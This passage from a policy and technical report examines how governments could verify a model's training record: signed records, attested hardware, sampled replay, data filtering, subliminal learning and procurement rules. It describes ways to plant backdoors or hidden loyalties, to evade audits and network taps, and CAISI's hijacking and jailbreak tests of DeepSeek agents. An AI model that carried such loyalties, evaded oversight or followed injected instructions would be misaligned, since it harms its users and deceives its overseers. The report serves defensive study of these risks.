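2. It writes a statement in a standard format called in-toto. The statement gives the fingerprint 9c4e and, among other claims, the root of the dataset, 37f6a60a.
3. The developer signs the statement with Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software, and delivers it with the weights.
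4. The buyer's software hashes the weights it received, confirms that the fingerprint is 9c4e and checks that the signature is the developer's.
5. It compares 37f6a60a with the dataset named in the contract, then admits the model, quarantines it or blocks it.

These checks would expose swapped weights or an edited statement. Tan and colleagues have not yet reported measurements of how well such a gate works, but hashing and signing take almost no computation compared with training.

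If the developer secretly trained on a fifth document and signed the same statement, every check would still pass, because a genuine signature doesn't make a statement true. Balan and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs. A camera can sign a picture, but cropping the picture invalidates the signature. The editing software can sign the cropped version, but then anyone who relies on that version has to trust the software.

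Attested hardware can help by signing the record in place of the company. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on this in 2025. In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a temporary key signs all the data and code loaded afterwards. To leave out the fifth document, a developer would then have to defeat the hardware. This is harder than writing a false statement, but after TEE.fail, a buyer can't ignore the possibility.

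### Hardware for governments that distrust each other

Rival governments have a harder problem, because neither is likely to trust a chip maker in the other's country. One proposal is to build hardware that both could inspect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a small guarantee processor beside each AI chip, with access to all the data going in and out. A sealed enclosure around the processor and the chip would erase the secret keys if anyone tampered with it.

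The guarantee processors would sign receipts containing hashes of the data used in each piece of work, then combine them into a record of how the model was made. The receipts could also support a claim that no secret training run took place in a data centre, because if they account for the full capacity of every chip there, no time is left for one. Training on a few hundred extra documents takes too little computing to show up in such a total, so catching them would depend on the data hashes.

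The verifier has to trust the design, the factory and the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would therefore publish the design, monitor the supply chain and let experts take sample chips apart. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that at least two of them agree on. They don't know whether the best existing enclosures would withstand an attack by a state. Everyone also has to trust whoever can approve software updates, possibly a group of governments.

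The target was large-scale deployment by 2027, and retrofitted parts would be the quickest hardware to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimated that versions built into new chips would displace older hardware in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that started today would reach that point between 2030 and 2034.

The MIRI draft rejects the idea of a chip that both sides trust. It points out that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemistry of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. In the proposed system, each government needs to trust only its own computers:

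1. Taps on the data centre's network hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover receives a copy of the same signal and can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
2. The prover keeps the original data.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover feeds the matching data into a sealed facility. It contains at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
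4. All three rerun the work. A result leaves the facility only if they agree.

Both sides must still trust the guards and the inspections of the cables and optical parts. The draft calls for a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These are requirements for a future design, and some of the components don't exist yet. Training is harder to monitor than serving because the taps must either surround the whole cluster or handle much faster connections inside it.

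Like other random checks, this one could miss a small amount of poison. Even after 3,000 clean checks, a run as long as Gensyn's could still contain about 80 false steps. According to the draft, limiting secret communication with the data centre to below kilobits per second is more realistic than stopping it completely. At one kilobit per second, someone could smuggle in 250 poisoned documents, about half a megabyte, in just over an hour. The draft lists backdoor detection as an open question.

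### How the methods compare

The last column of this table assumes that the declared data is clean. If someone poisons that data, only an audit of the finished model, of the methods listed, can sometimes detect it.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Who could still deceive the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries and membership inference | The model probably trained on a particular text | Small | A developer who filters out the canaries |
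| Audit of the finished model | The model has a hidden behaviour, if the audit finds it | Small compared with training | Anyone who uses a rare cue or prepares the model for the audit |
| Proof-of-Training-Data, by Choi and colleagues | Most of the declared data went into training | About 1.3% of training compute, plus replays | A developer who adds a few hundred documents |
| Exact replay | The replayed steps are genuine | Up to a full repeat of the training | A developer whose false steps escape the sample |
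| Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | A random sample of updates is genuine | Up to 19% more training time at a 1% check rate | A developer with few false updates, or one who extracts the recorder's keys |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The committed data and procedure produced the weights | Roughly 1,000 times the training or more | Someone who hides poison in the starting weights or procedure, or breaks the cryptography |
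| Sampled zero-knowledge proof, planned by Peigné and colleagues | A random sample of the calculations is genuine | An estimated 2–10% overhead, plus about $326,000 for proofs | A developer with few false steps |
| Trusted execution environment | Known code ran on known data, and a known model is answering | 10–13% more training time and 1–3% for serving, on eight GPUs | Anyone with physical access to the server, or the chip maker |
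| Signed records, as proposed by Tan and colleagues | Who made a claim, and that it hasn't changed | Very small | Whoever signs, or controls what gets signed |
| Guarantee processors, proposed by Petrie and colleagues | What each chip did, and with which data | Unknown, as nobody has deployed them | Someone who defeats the enclosure, corrupts the factory or controls updates |
| Network taps and sealed replay, from the MIRI draft | A random sample of the recorded work is genuine | A target of under 10% of hardware cost | A developer with few false steps, or one who gets data past the taps |

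## If the training record is true, is the model free of corruption?

The comparison of methods assumed that the declared data was clean, which a buyer can't take for granted. Suppose a government has a complete and true record of the data, the procedure and the resulting weights, which is everything those methods are meant to provide. It could then be fairly confident that the model lacks certain kinds of knowledge, but it would know much less about whether the model has a hidden loyalty.

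### Leaving data out can leave out an ability

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if its developer removes that subject from the training data. The researchers chose biology related to biological weapons, and measured the models' knowledge with public exam questions on fairly harmless background material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. Only the filtering differed, so they could attribute differences in knowledge to the data.

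The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The second used a small language model to check whether a flagged document was really about the unwanted subject. The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The weak version used the second stage only for the last 50 billion tokens. Even using both stages throughout would have added less than 1% to the computing.

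Anyone who always picked the longest answer would have got 46% of the exam right, so O'Brien and colleagues first dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
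| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either version of the biology exam. The filtered models therefore scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately, and somewhat better than chance on multiple choice. Their general abilities barely changed.

Filtering also had a lasting effect. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, the models still scored below the unfiltered one. The effect of a rival method, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model, wore off quickly, even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

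Later experiments mostly found that filtering works, but their results differ on how hard it is to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed single words and phrases, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The fraction was about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Filtering was more effective in larger models.

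Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but mostly preserved their other performance. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability, and for the largest model this took about $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. Obtaining that data could cost much more, since O'Brien and colleagues report that creating the datasets and exams they used cost over $200,000.

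A buyer who relies on a model lacking some ability needs a training record that covers every step up to the delivered file, because a short, cheap, undeclared fine-tuning run at the end could restore that ability.

### Ignorance is different from loyalty

The filtered models could still use knowledge that somebody gave them. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such material by itself.

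Filtering also seems to be worse at preventing bad tendencies than at removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because those facts come from a small number of documents, but that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or willing to help a criminal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

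A secret loyalty is a disposition that relies on ordinary knowledge and skills. A model that favours a particular minister needs to recognise the minister's name, which will often be in the prompt, and to write persuasively. A government can't ask for a model that knows nothing about persuasion. It also can't easily ask for a coding assistant that doesn't know what a security hole looks like, because the assistant needs that knowledge to avoid writing one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an open problem for filtering training data.

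A true record helps with loyalties mainly because an auditor can search it for planted examples, like those in Lamerton and Roger's experiments, knowing that the developer hasn't deleted them. If someone discovers a backdoor's cue two years later, investigators can also search the record for the cue and find out which source supplied it.

Searching training data is much easier than reading it. The pre-training data in *Deep Ignorance* had about 410 million documents. At one minute each, one person working full-time would need about 3,400 years to read them all, so an auditor has to rely on software to check most of them.

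### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains one million unwanted documents and a filter finds 99.9% of them. That leaves 1,000. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested. To leave fewer than 250, the filter would have to find more than 99.975%. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* found about 98% of the unwanted documents in a test set, and at that rate it would miss about 20,000 of the million.

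Missing 2% did not matter much in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model needs a lot of text to learn a field of science. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of words and word fragments, but filtering with it still worked well. A backdoor can depend on a few hundred documents, so filtering with the same error rate could fail to prevent one.

This comparison understates a little how well filters can work, because a useful backdoor seems to need far more documents than one that produces gibberish. Hu and colleagues used half a million. A filter that caught 99.9% of them would leave 500, and in their experiments even 2,500 had very little effect.

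These calculations assume that the filter's mistakes are spread evenly over the documents. But an attacker's documents usually resemble one another, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives who first work out what gets past the company's filter and then flood public code repositories with it. The filter's average score on ordinary bad documents would then have almost no bearing on how many of the operatives' documents it caught.

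Developers can make the filter stricter, up to a point, without doing much harm to the model. EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind *Deep Ignorance*, concluded in its summary of the work that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The keyword list removed tens of millions of documents, many of them harmless, and this barely affected the models' performance. But a stricter filter doesn't help against poison on a subject that nobody suspected, because developers have to choose which subjects it looks for.

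Filters also look for documents about a subject, but Rathi and Radford point out that some text may improve an ability without mentioning it, and that a classifier could let such text through. They note that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Harmless-looking items can also combine to teach a model something that none of them contains.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

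In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect known as subliminal learning, which is especially awkward for anyone who hopes to check a model by reading its training data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the design and extend it:

1. Take a model and make it favour a particular animal, such as the owl. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers, and remove anything that refers to the animal.
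3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers.
4. Ask the student about animals. It now tends to favour owls too.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a + b, and the numbers it writes depend only on a. Training it to prefer owls raises both weights to 1, so its preference rises to 2 and the numbers it writes also change slightly. A fresh copy that learns to write the same numbers has to raise a to 1, which raises its preference for owls to 1, although no training example mentioned an owl. In a model that started from different random weights, the numbers might depend on weights that don't affect its preference for owls, and copying them would then leave that preference unchanged.

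This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that the trait passed only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that three animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families.

Tang and colleagues have since found exceptions, mostly with small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than every student in a comparison group trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had trained on their data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. A shared base model therefore matters a lot in this test, but it isn't necessary.

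On-policy distillation is a common training method in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives a probability for every possible next word. With this method, it mattered less whether the teacher and student came from the same model. Preferences passed between different models, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The researchers had screened the text for mentions of the animal and related words, so the preference could only have come through the teacher's probabilities, and an auditor who read all the text would have found nothing wrong.

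*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and abilities, not just a fondness for owls, can pass from one model to another through unrelated data. In one test, the teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student from the same base model got better at counting after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far below the teacher. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as without the specially trained teacher. Nobody seems to have transferred a loyalty that involves planning on someone's behalf, and the effects so far are often weak or sensitive to the set-up. Still, a chief executive with one corrupted model could use it to write training data for the next, and every document in the training record would look innocent.

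### The history of synthetic data and rewards

If a model wrote part of the training data, a complete record has to cover that model too. This problem already arises in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two teacher models, one through large-scale reinforcement learning and one for safety and alignment, and then merging their abilities through on-policy distillation. A record of the distillation stage alone would contain Beam's own text and the teachers' probabilities. To find out whether someone had corrupted the safety teacher, a verifier would also need the record of that teacher's training, including the data and the rewards.

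The teacher may have had teachers of its own, and the chain is hard to trace fully because web pages now contain a lot of model-generated text whose source nobody recorded. A verifier could still ask the developer to commit to each teacher's weights, prompts and random seeds, then regenerate a sample of the synthetic data to confirm that the named teacher generated it. This rules out the secret use of a different teacher, but it can't show that the named teacher was uncorrupted.

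Filters and auditing tools raise the same question. In *Deep Ignorance*, Meta's Llama 3.3 produced the list of forbidden terms and labelled some of the examples used to train the filter's second stage. If an attacker had corrupted Llama to miss certain documents, the filter might have missed them too.

In reinforcement learning, rewards often come from a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models based on Llama with ones based on Google's Gemma and found consistent differences in the values they favoured. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same source and quantity of data. Two developers could therefore use identical examples of good answers and still push their models in different directions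 because they built their reward models from different base models.

A small reward can change a model's behaviour beyond the setting it was meant for. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward meant to encourage good answers in that style accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions, and the habit spread to other styles. OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and staff noticed that it also tended to mention goblins.

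Nobody planned this, and users could see it happening. A reward that slightly favoured one contractor's products would be much harder to notice. Finding it would require examining the reward model and the scoring rules, or at least a large sample of answers with their scores.

### A ministry with a valid proof

Suppose a ministry wants a model to draft briefings and review contracts. The developer commits to a dataset D and a procedure P, then supplies a valid zero-knowledge proof that training on D by P produced the weights. The ministry confirms that the fingerprint of the file it received matches that of the proven weights. Assume also, in the proof's favor, that the cryptography holds, training began from random weights, and the ministry helped choose the random numbers.

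The ministry now knows that every update followed P, that no data outside D and P influenced the weights, and that nobody edited or swapped the weights afterwards. If it later asks whether a particular text was in D, the developer can prove the answer, at least for exact copies.

It doesn't know what D contains. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data, so the ministry may hold only a fingerprint of it. It still has the following work to do, or to give to someone it trusts:

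- Read the post-training examples. If there are 100,000 of them and each takes a minute, this is about ten months' work for one person.
- Search the pre-training data for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of pages that repeat an odd phrase near the name of a contractor or politician.
- Read the code for P, including the scoring rules, and test any reward model.
- Ask for the training records of every model that wrote or scored part of the data.
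- Audit the finished model, because poison may have got past all these checks.

How much the proof helps depends on whom the ministry suspects:

| Suspect | What the proof rules out | What the suspect could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts poisoned web pages | Nothing | Got the pages into D |
| An intruder in the developer's network | Changing the data after the commitment, or swapping the weights | Altered D before the commitment |
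| A rogue employee | Adding secret data or editing the weights during training | Put poison in D, or tilted the rewards in P |
| The chief executive | Ordering staff to add secret data or edit the weights | Had a corrupted model write part of D, or approved a tilted P |
| An official of the ministry | Arranging a secret change to the weights with someone at the company | Asked for a P that favours the official, or chosen an auditor who won't look |

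Suppose the ministry thought there was a 1% chance of a hidden loyalty, and that a culprit was equally likely to use undeclared changes or declared data. A valid proof would cut the chance to about 0.5%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because a culprit who knew the ministry would demand a proof would have put the poison in D or P.

Hiding the poison in D is riskier for the culprit, who can't remove it later without breaking the commitment. Anyone who gets permission to search the data, perhaps after a change of government, might find it. That search is possible only if someone keeps a full copy of D, because the fingerprint can expose an altered copy but can't restore one the developer has deleted.

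## What do governments ask of AI suppliers today?

No government appears to ask for a proof like the one the imaginary ministry received. Government buyers mostly accept documents and signed statements from suppliers, and some reserve the right to test the model. In a few of their rules, they also ask for facts that a verifier would want to check, such as where training took place or whether a foreign government asked for changes.

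### The American rule on biased models

The main US rule for buying language models is about political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, explains how agencies should do this. It covers language models that agencies buy for any purpose, but only encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems. It lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

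Under M-26-04, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A secret loyalty to a political party would break this rule, but a coding model that inserts security holes for a foreign intelligence service might not, because a security hole is not a partisan or ideological judgment.

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary "cards" about the model, guides for users and a way to report bad answers. Only the cards are likely to cover training, and they often give just a summary. An agency that wants to know more may ask about:

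- steps in training that affect how factual the answers are
- any training that took place outside the United States, and in which country
- any changes made to comply with another government's regulations
- the results of the vendor's own tests for bias, and how it ran them

These questions are sensible, but the vendor supplies all the answers. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as weights, which would rule out most white-box audits. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only where practicable.

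Agencies often buy through resellers, who know only what the developer chooses to tell them, so a reseller could pass on a false model card in good faith. If an agency downloads a model under a free, open-source licence, the contract requirements don't apply, but the agency should still do its own checks before using it.

### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. After industry objected, GSA revised the clause in June and issued it on 28 September. It took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

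| | March draft | Version issued in September |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including foreign-made components | Contractors must use American systems as much as possible |
| Changes made for foreign governments | Disclose any changes made to comply with rules other than those of the US federal government | Disclose, after due diligence, any changes a foreign government asked for or required |
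| Changes that increase bias or weaken safeguards | Notify the government within 7 days of identifying them | Notify the government within 7 days |
| Switching to a different model | Give 30 days' notice, and try to offer a trial of the new version | Give 30 days' notice |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | The contractor passes duties to subcontractors that handle government data |
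| Accuracy and neutrality | Make commercial efforts to keep the model truthful and nonpartisan | Make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |

The notice periods help an agency decide when to repeat its tests. They work only if the contractor knows about the change and is willing to report it, so they offer little protection against someone who corrupts a model on purpose. The disclosure about foreign governments has the same limit. A contractor can report that a foreign ministry asked for certain topics to be censored, but it can't report that foreign spies poisoned the data if it doesn't know they did.

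The change in who has the duties may matter more. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, an Nvidia executive argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives government data can't leak it, but the company that trained a model is best placed to corrupt it. If a contractor downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers, the developer never handles government data, so the clause's duties apparently wouldn't apply to the only company that knows how the model was made.

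The contractor is still responsible for following the clause. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the contractor can show compliance with attestations from its subcontractors and records of its own due diligence. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the contractor may have to rely on the model's provider to learn about changes, incidents and foreign requests. The agency could then receive a signed statement from the contractor that depends on a signed statement from another company.

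Some of the dropped wording came closer to addressing the problem of secret loyalties. The March draft would have required contractors to document known biases on request, including "personal considerations" and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". Those terms nearly describe a model that secretly serves its maker's chief executive, though the requirement would have covered only biases the contractor knew about. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the June version prohibited contractors from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or a model's standing instructions. The final clause replaced all of those duties with the promise of reasonable efforts. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods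 related to the old principles if the government asks.

#### Open models

The final clause treats models differently depending on whether outsiders can inspect their training data. A "fully open model" is one whose developer has published its design, weights, code and datasets. An "open-weight model" has public weights but no public training code or data. Contractors must pass the requirements about foreign control down to the suppliers of open-weight models, but not to the suppliers of fully open models.

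This is a reasonable distinction, since anyone can search published data for planted examples. But the definition, as Wiley summarises it, doesn't require evidence that the published data produced the published weights. Ruling out undeclared data would require an exact replay of the training, like the one Donaghy and colleagues made possible for their small model.

#### The right to test

The final clause also lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. The March draft let the government test the working system with its own benchmarks and keep them secret from the contractor, which would make it harder to prepare a model for them.

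These would be black-box tests, though. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent usually missed the planted behaviour when it used only ordinary chat, even though it was looking for hidden behaviours. A benchmark that scores political neutrality would probably do worse at finding a security hole that appears only when a certain contractor is named.

### What a lie could cost

A supplier that signs a false statement to win a federal contract can be liable under the False Claims Act. The law applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, or knowingly makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim.

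Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a coding assistant, and the developer certifies that it trained the model only on a listed set of sources. If undeclared training data turns out to have made the assistant worthless to the agency, the developer could owe $30 million plus penalties.

The false statement must have been material, meaning it could naturally have influenced the decision to pay. Under M-26-04, agencies should mark the relevant transparency requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This label helps the government's case but doesn't settle it, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a contract label alone does not make a requirement material. If officials knew a statement was false and kept paying anyway, a court may conclude that it wasn't material.

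The government also has to show that the supplier acted knowingly. The Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so a company can't avoid liability by refusing to check. But a reseller who made honest inquiries and was convincingly lied to would probably not be liable. Vague promises are also hard to prove false, because a company accused of failing to make "reasonable efforts" can point to whatever efforts it made. A specific claim such as "We used no data outside this list" is either true or false.

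The agency still can't tell from any of this whether the statement is true. If the developer thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected cost of lying is about $1.5 million, while the contract is worth $10 million. Someone who corrupts a model to gain political power would care even less about the fine.

The Act does give insiders a strong incentive to speak up, for example if an engineer sees undeclared data go into a training run. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, which in this example would be $4.5 million to $9 million. Reporting by insiders may be more useful against a dishonest company than any document agencies request. It works less well if only two or three people know, and hardly at all in Davidson and colleagues' scenario, where AI systems do the work and no employee needs to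 know.

It also depends on the government wanting the truth to come out. The Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case and usually succeeds, so an administration involved in the corruption could try to end the case early.

### Guidance on data and bills of materials

Official security guidance recommends stronger evidence than procurement rules require, but suppliers mostly don't have to follow it. For example, the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies recommends hashes, digital signatures and certification by model providers.

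An AI bill of materials, which lists a system's models and datasets as well as its software components, would put some of this information into a standard form. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the G7 published guidance on what such a list should contain. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a company that learns of a flaw in a component can search its lists to find which of its products use that component.

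Bills of materials would help with known problems. If researchers discovered that somebody had poisoned a popular public dataset, an agency with bills of materials for 50 models could find the affected ones in minutes instead of writing to 50 suppliers and waiting. They would help much less with unknown problems, because the supplier decides what goes into the list, even with signed records of the kind Tan and colleagues propose. Even an honest list usually names only whole datasets, so it wouldn't show which of a billion web pages contained the poison.

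The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025. Under the code, developers who train on public web data should record the address of each source and when they collected it, so that they can check later whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data. They should also publish hashes of the model components they release, so that recipients can confirm they have the genuine files. Both measures take little effort, and the first would help investigators a great deal. Britain's procurement guidance lets public bodies ask bidders how they use AI, but no British rule on public buying appears to require evidence about a model's training data.

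### Europe's public summary

The European Union's disclosure duty goes further than US rules in that it applies whether or not the customer is a government. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

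The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources more generally, and say whether they trained on users' data or on text generated by other models. For text scraped from the web, they have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer.

The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. A newspaper can look for its own domain, but a missing domain may be among the 90% that aren't listed. The summary is poorly suited to finding poison. If a developer scraped two million domains, the summary would list 200,000, and an attacker could use any of the other 1.8 million. Poison on a huge listed site, such as a public code repository, would be just as hard to find, because the summary doesn't identify individual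 pages.

Under the Act's recitals, the EU's AI Office should check whether a developer has met its duty without reviewing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. But developers must keep technical documentation of where their data came from and how they selected it, and give it to the office on request. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or other technical means such as the source code. These powers give European officials the legal basis for a fairly serious investigation. However, developers' duties don't include keeping the checkpoints and data order needed for a replay, so the best evidence may no longer exist by the time an investigator asks for it.

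Separate rules in the Act for high-risk systems call for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These leave the supplier to choose the measures.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Military buyers have the most obvious reason to fear corrupted models. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning and tampering. The act also aimed to keep models from the Chinese company DeepSeek out of defence systems. Banning a supplier is much simpler than checking one, and makes sense if the buyer has good alternatives and no way to check. But a ban on Chinese models doesn't protect against an American model trained on web pages that Chinese operatives have poisoned.

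In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the American developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, its best-known use of supply-chain powers against an AI company. The designation had little to do with training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, it barred defence contractors from using the company's technology. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using it.

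The dispute was about permitted uses. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. One of the laws the Pentagon relied on defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. The government has not publicly offered technical evidence that Anthropic planted anything in a model or tampered with one.

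The government argued in court that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. It said that if Anthropic decided the armed forces had broken one of its rules, the company might disable its model or change the model's behavior, possibly during an operation. Officials therefore treated the company's insistence on its own rules as a security risk in itself.

Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its views, and that Congress had written the law to deal with hostile sabotage, not contract disagreements. It also said it could not alter or switch off a model already running inside the military's classified systems.

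Both sides could have checked that last claim. If the military holds the weights on its own machines, it can record their fingerprint when it finishes testing and check that it still matches before each use. A match would show that nobody had changed the file. Cryptography can't resolve the government's deeper objection, which is that it doesn't want to depend on a supplier that may refuse its next request. That is a question of contracts and trust, because no technical check can show how a company will behave in a future dispute.

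In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding that Anthropic would likely prove they were unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Tom's Hardware reported in June that the litigation was still unresolved.

The quarrel also influenced the GSA clause. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the March draft followed the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the company's own policies. By June, GSA had pulled back from that broad licence, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks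 Feedback* (2026).

A buyer worried about secret loyalties might see this part of the draft as a risk, because a model that never refuses the government would also not refuse an official who misuses it, as in the coup scenarios of Davidson and colleagues. But a supplier's leaders could also abuse their power to decide what the model refuses.

### Testing Chinese models

When a government can't get training records from a foreign developer, it can at least test the model. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models against American ones on performance, cost, security and political content.

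CAISI built AI agents from DeepSeek's models and leading American ones, then tried to hijack them with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agents were working on. Agents based on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the instructions 12 times as often as those based on the American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common trick for getting past safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

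A buyer could reasonably use these results to reject the model because it is so easy to hijack, whatever the reason. But it is hard to tell from them how the model got that way. DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training. The political answers could have come from Chinese government instructions, a company's attempt to obey Chinese law, or the large amount of Chinese state media on the web. These three political explanations would produce similar scores, but only the first two involve a deliberate choice about the model.

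These comparisons also do not rule out a planted backdoor, triggered by a rare cue, in either country's models. An agency that accepts an American model because it scored better has assumed, probably reasonably, that the attacker it fears most is Chinese.

### Secret tests before release

The US government also tests some American models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required agencies to create a classified benchmark of AI models' ability at hacking and other cyber tasks. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing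 it to other trusted partners.

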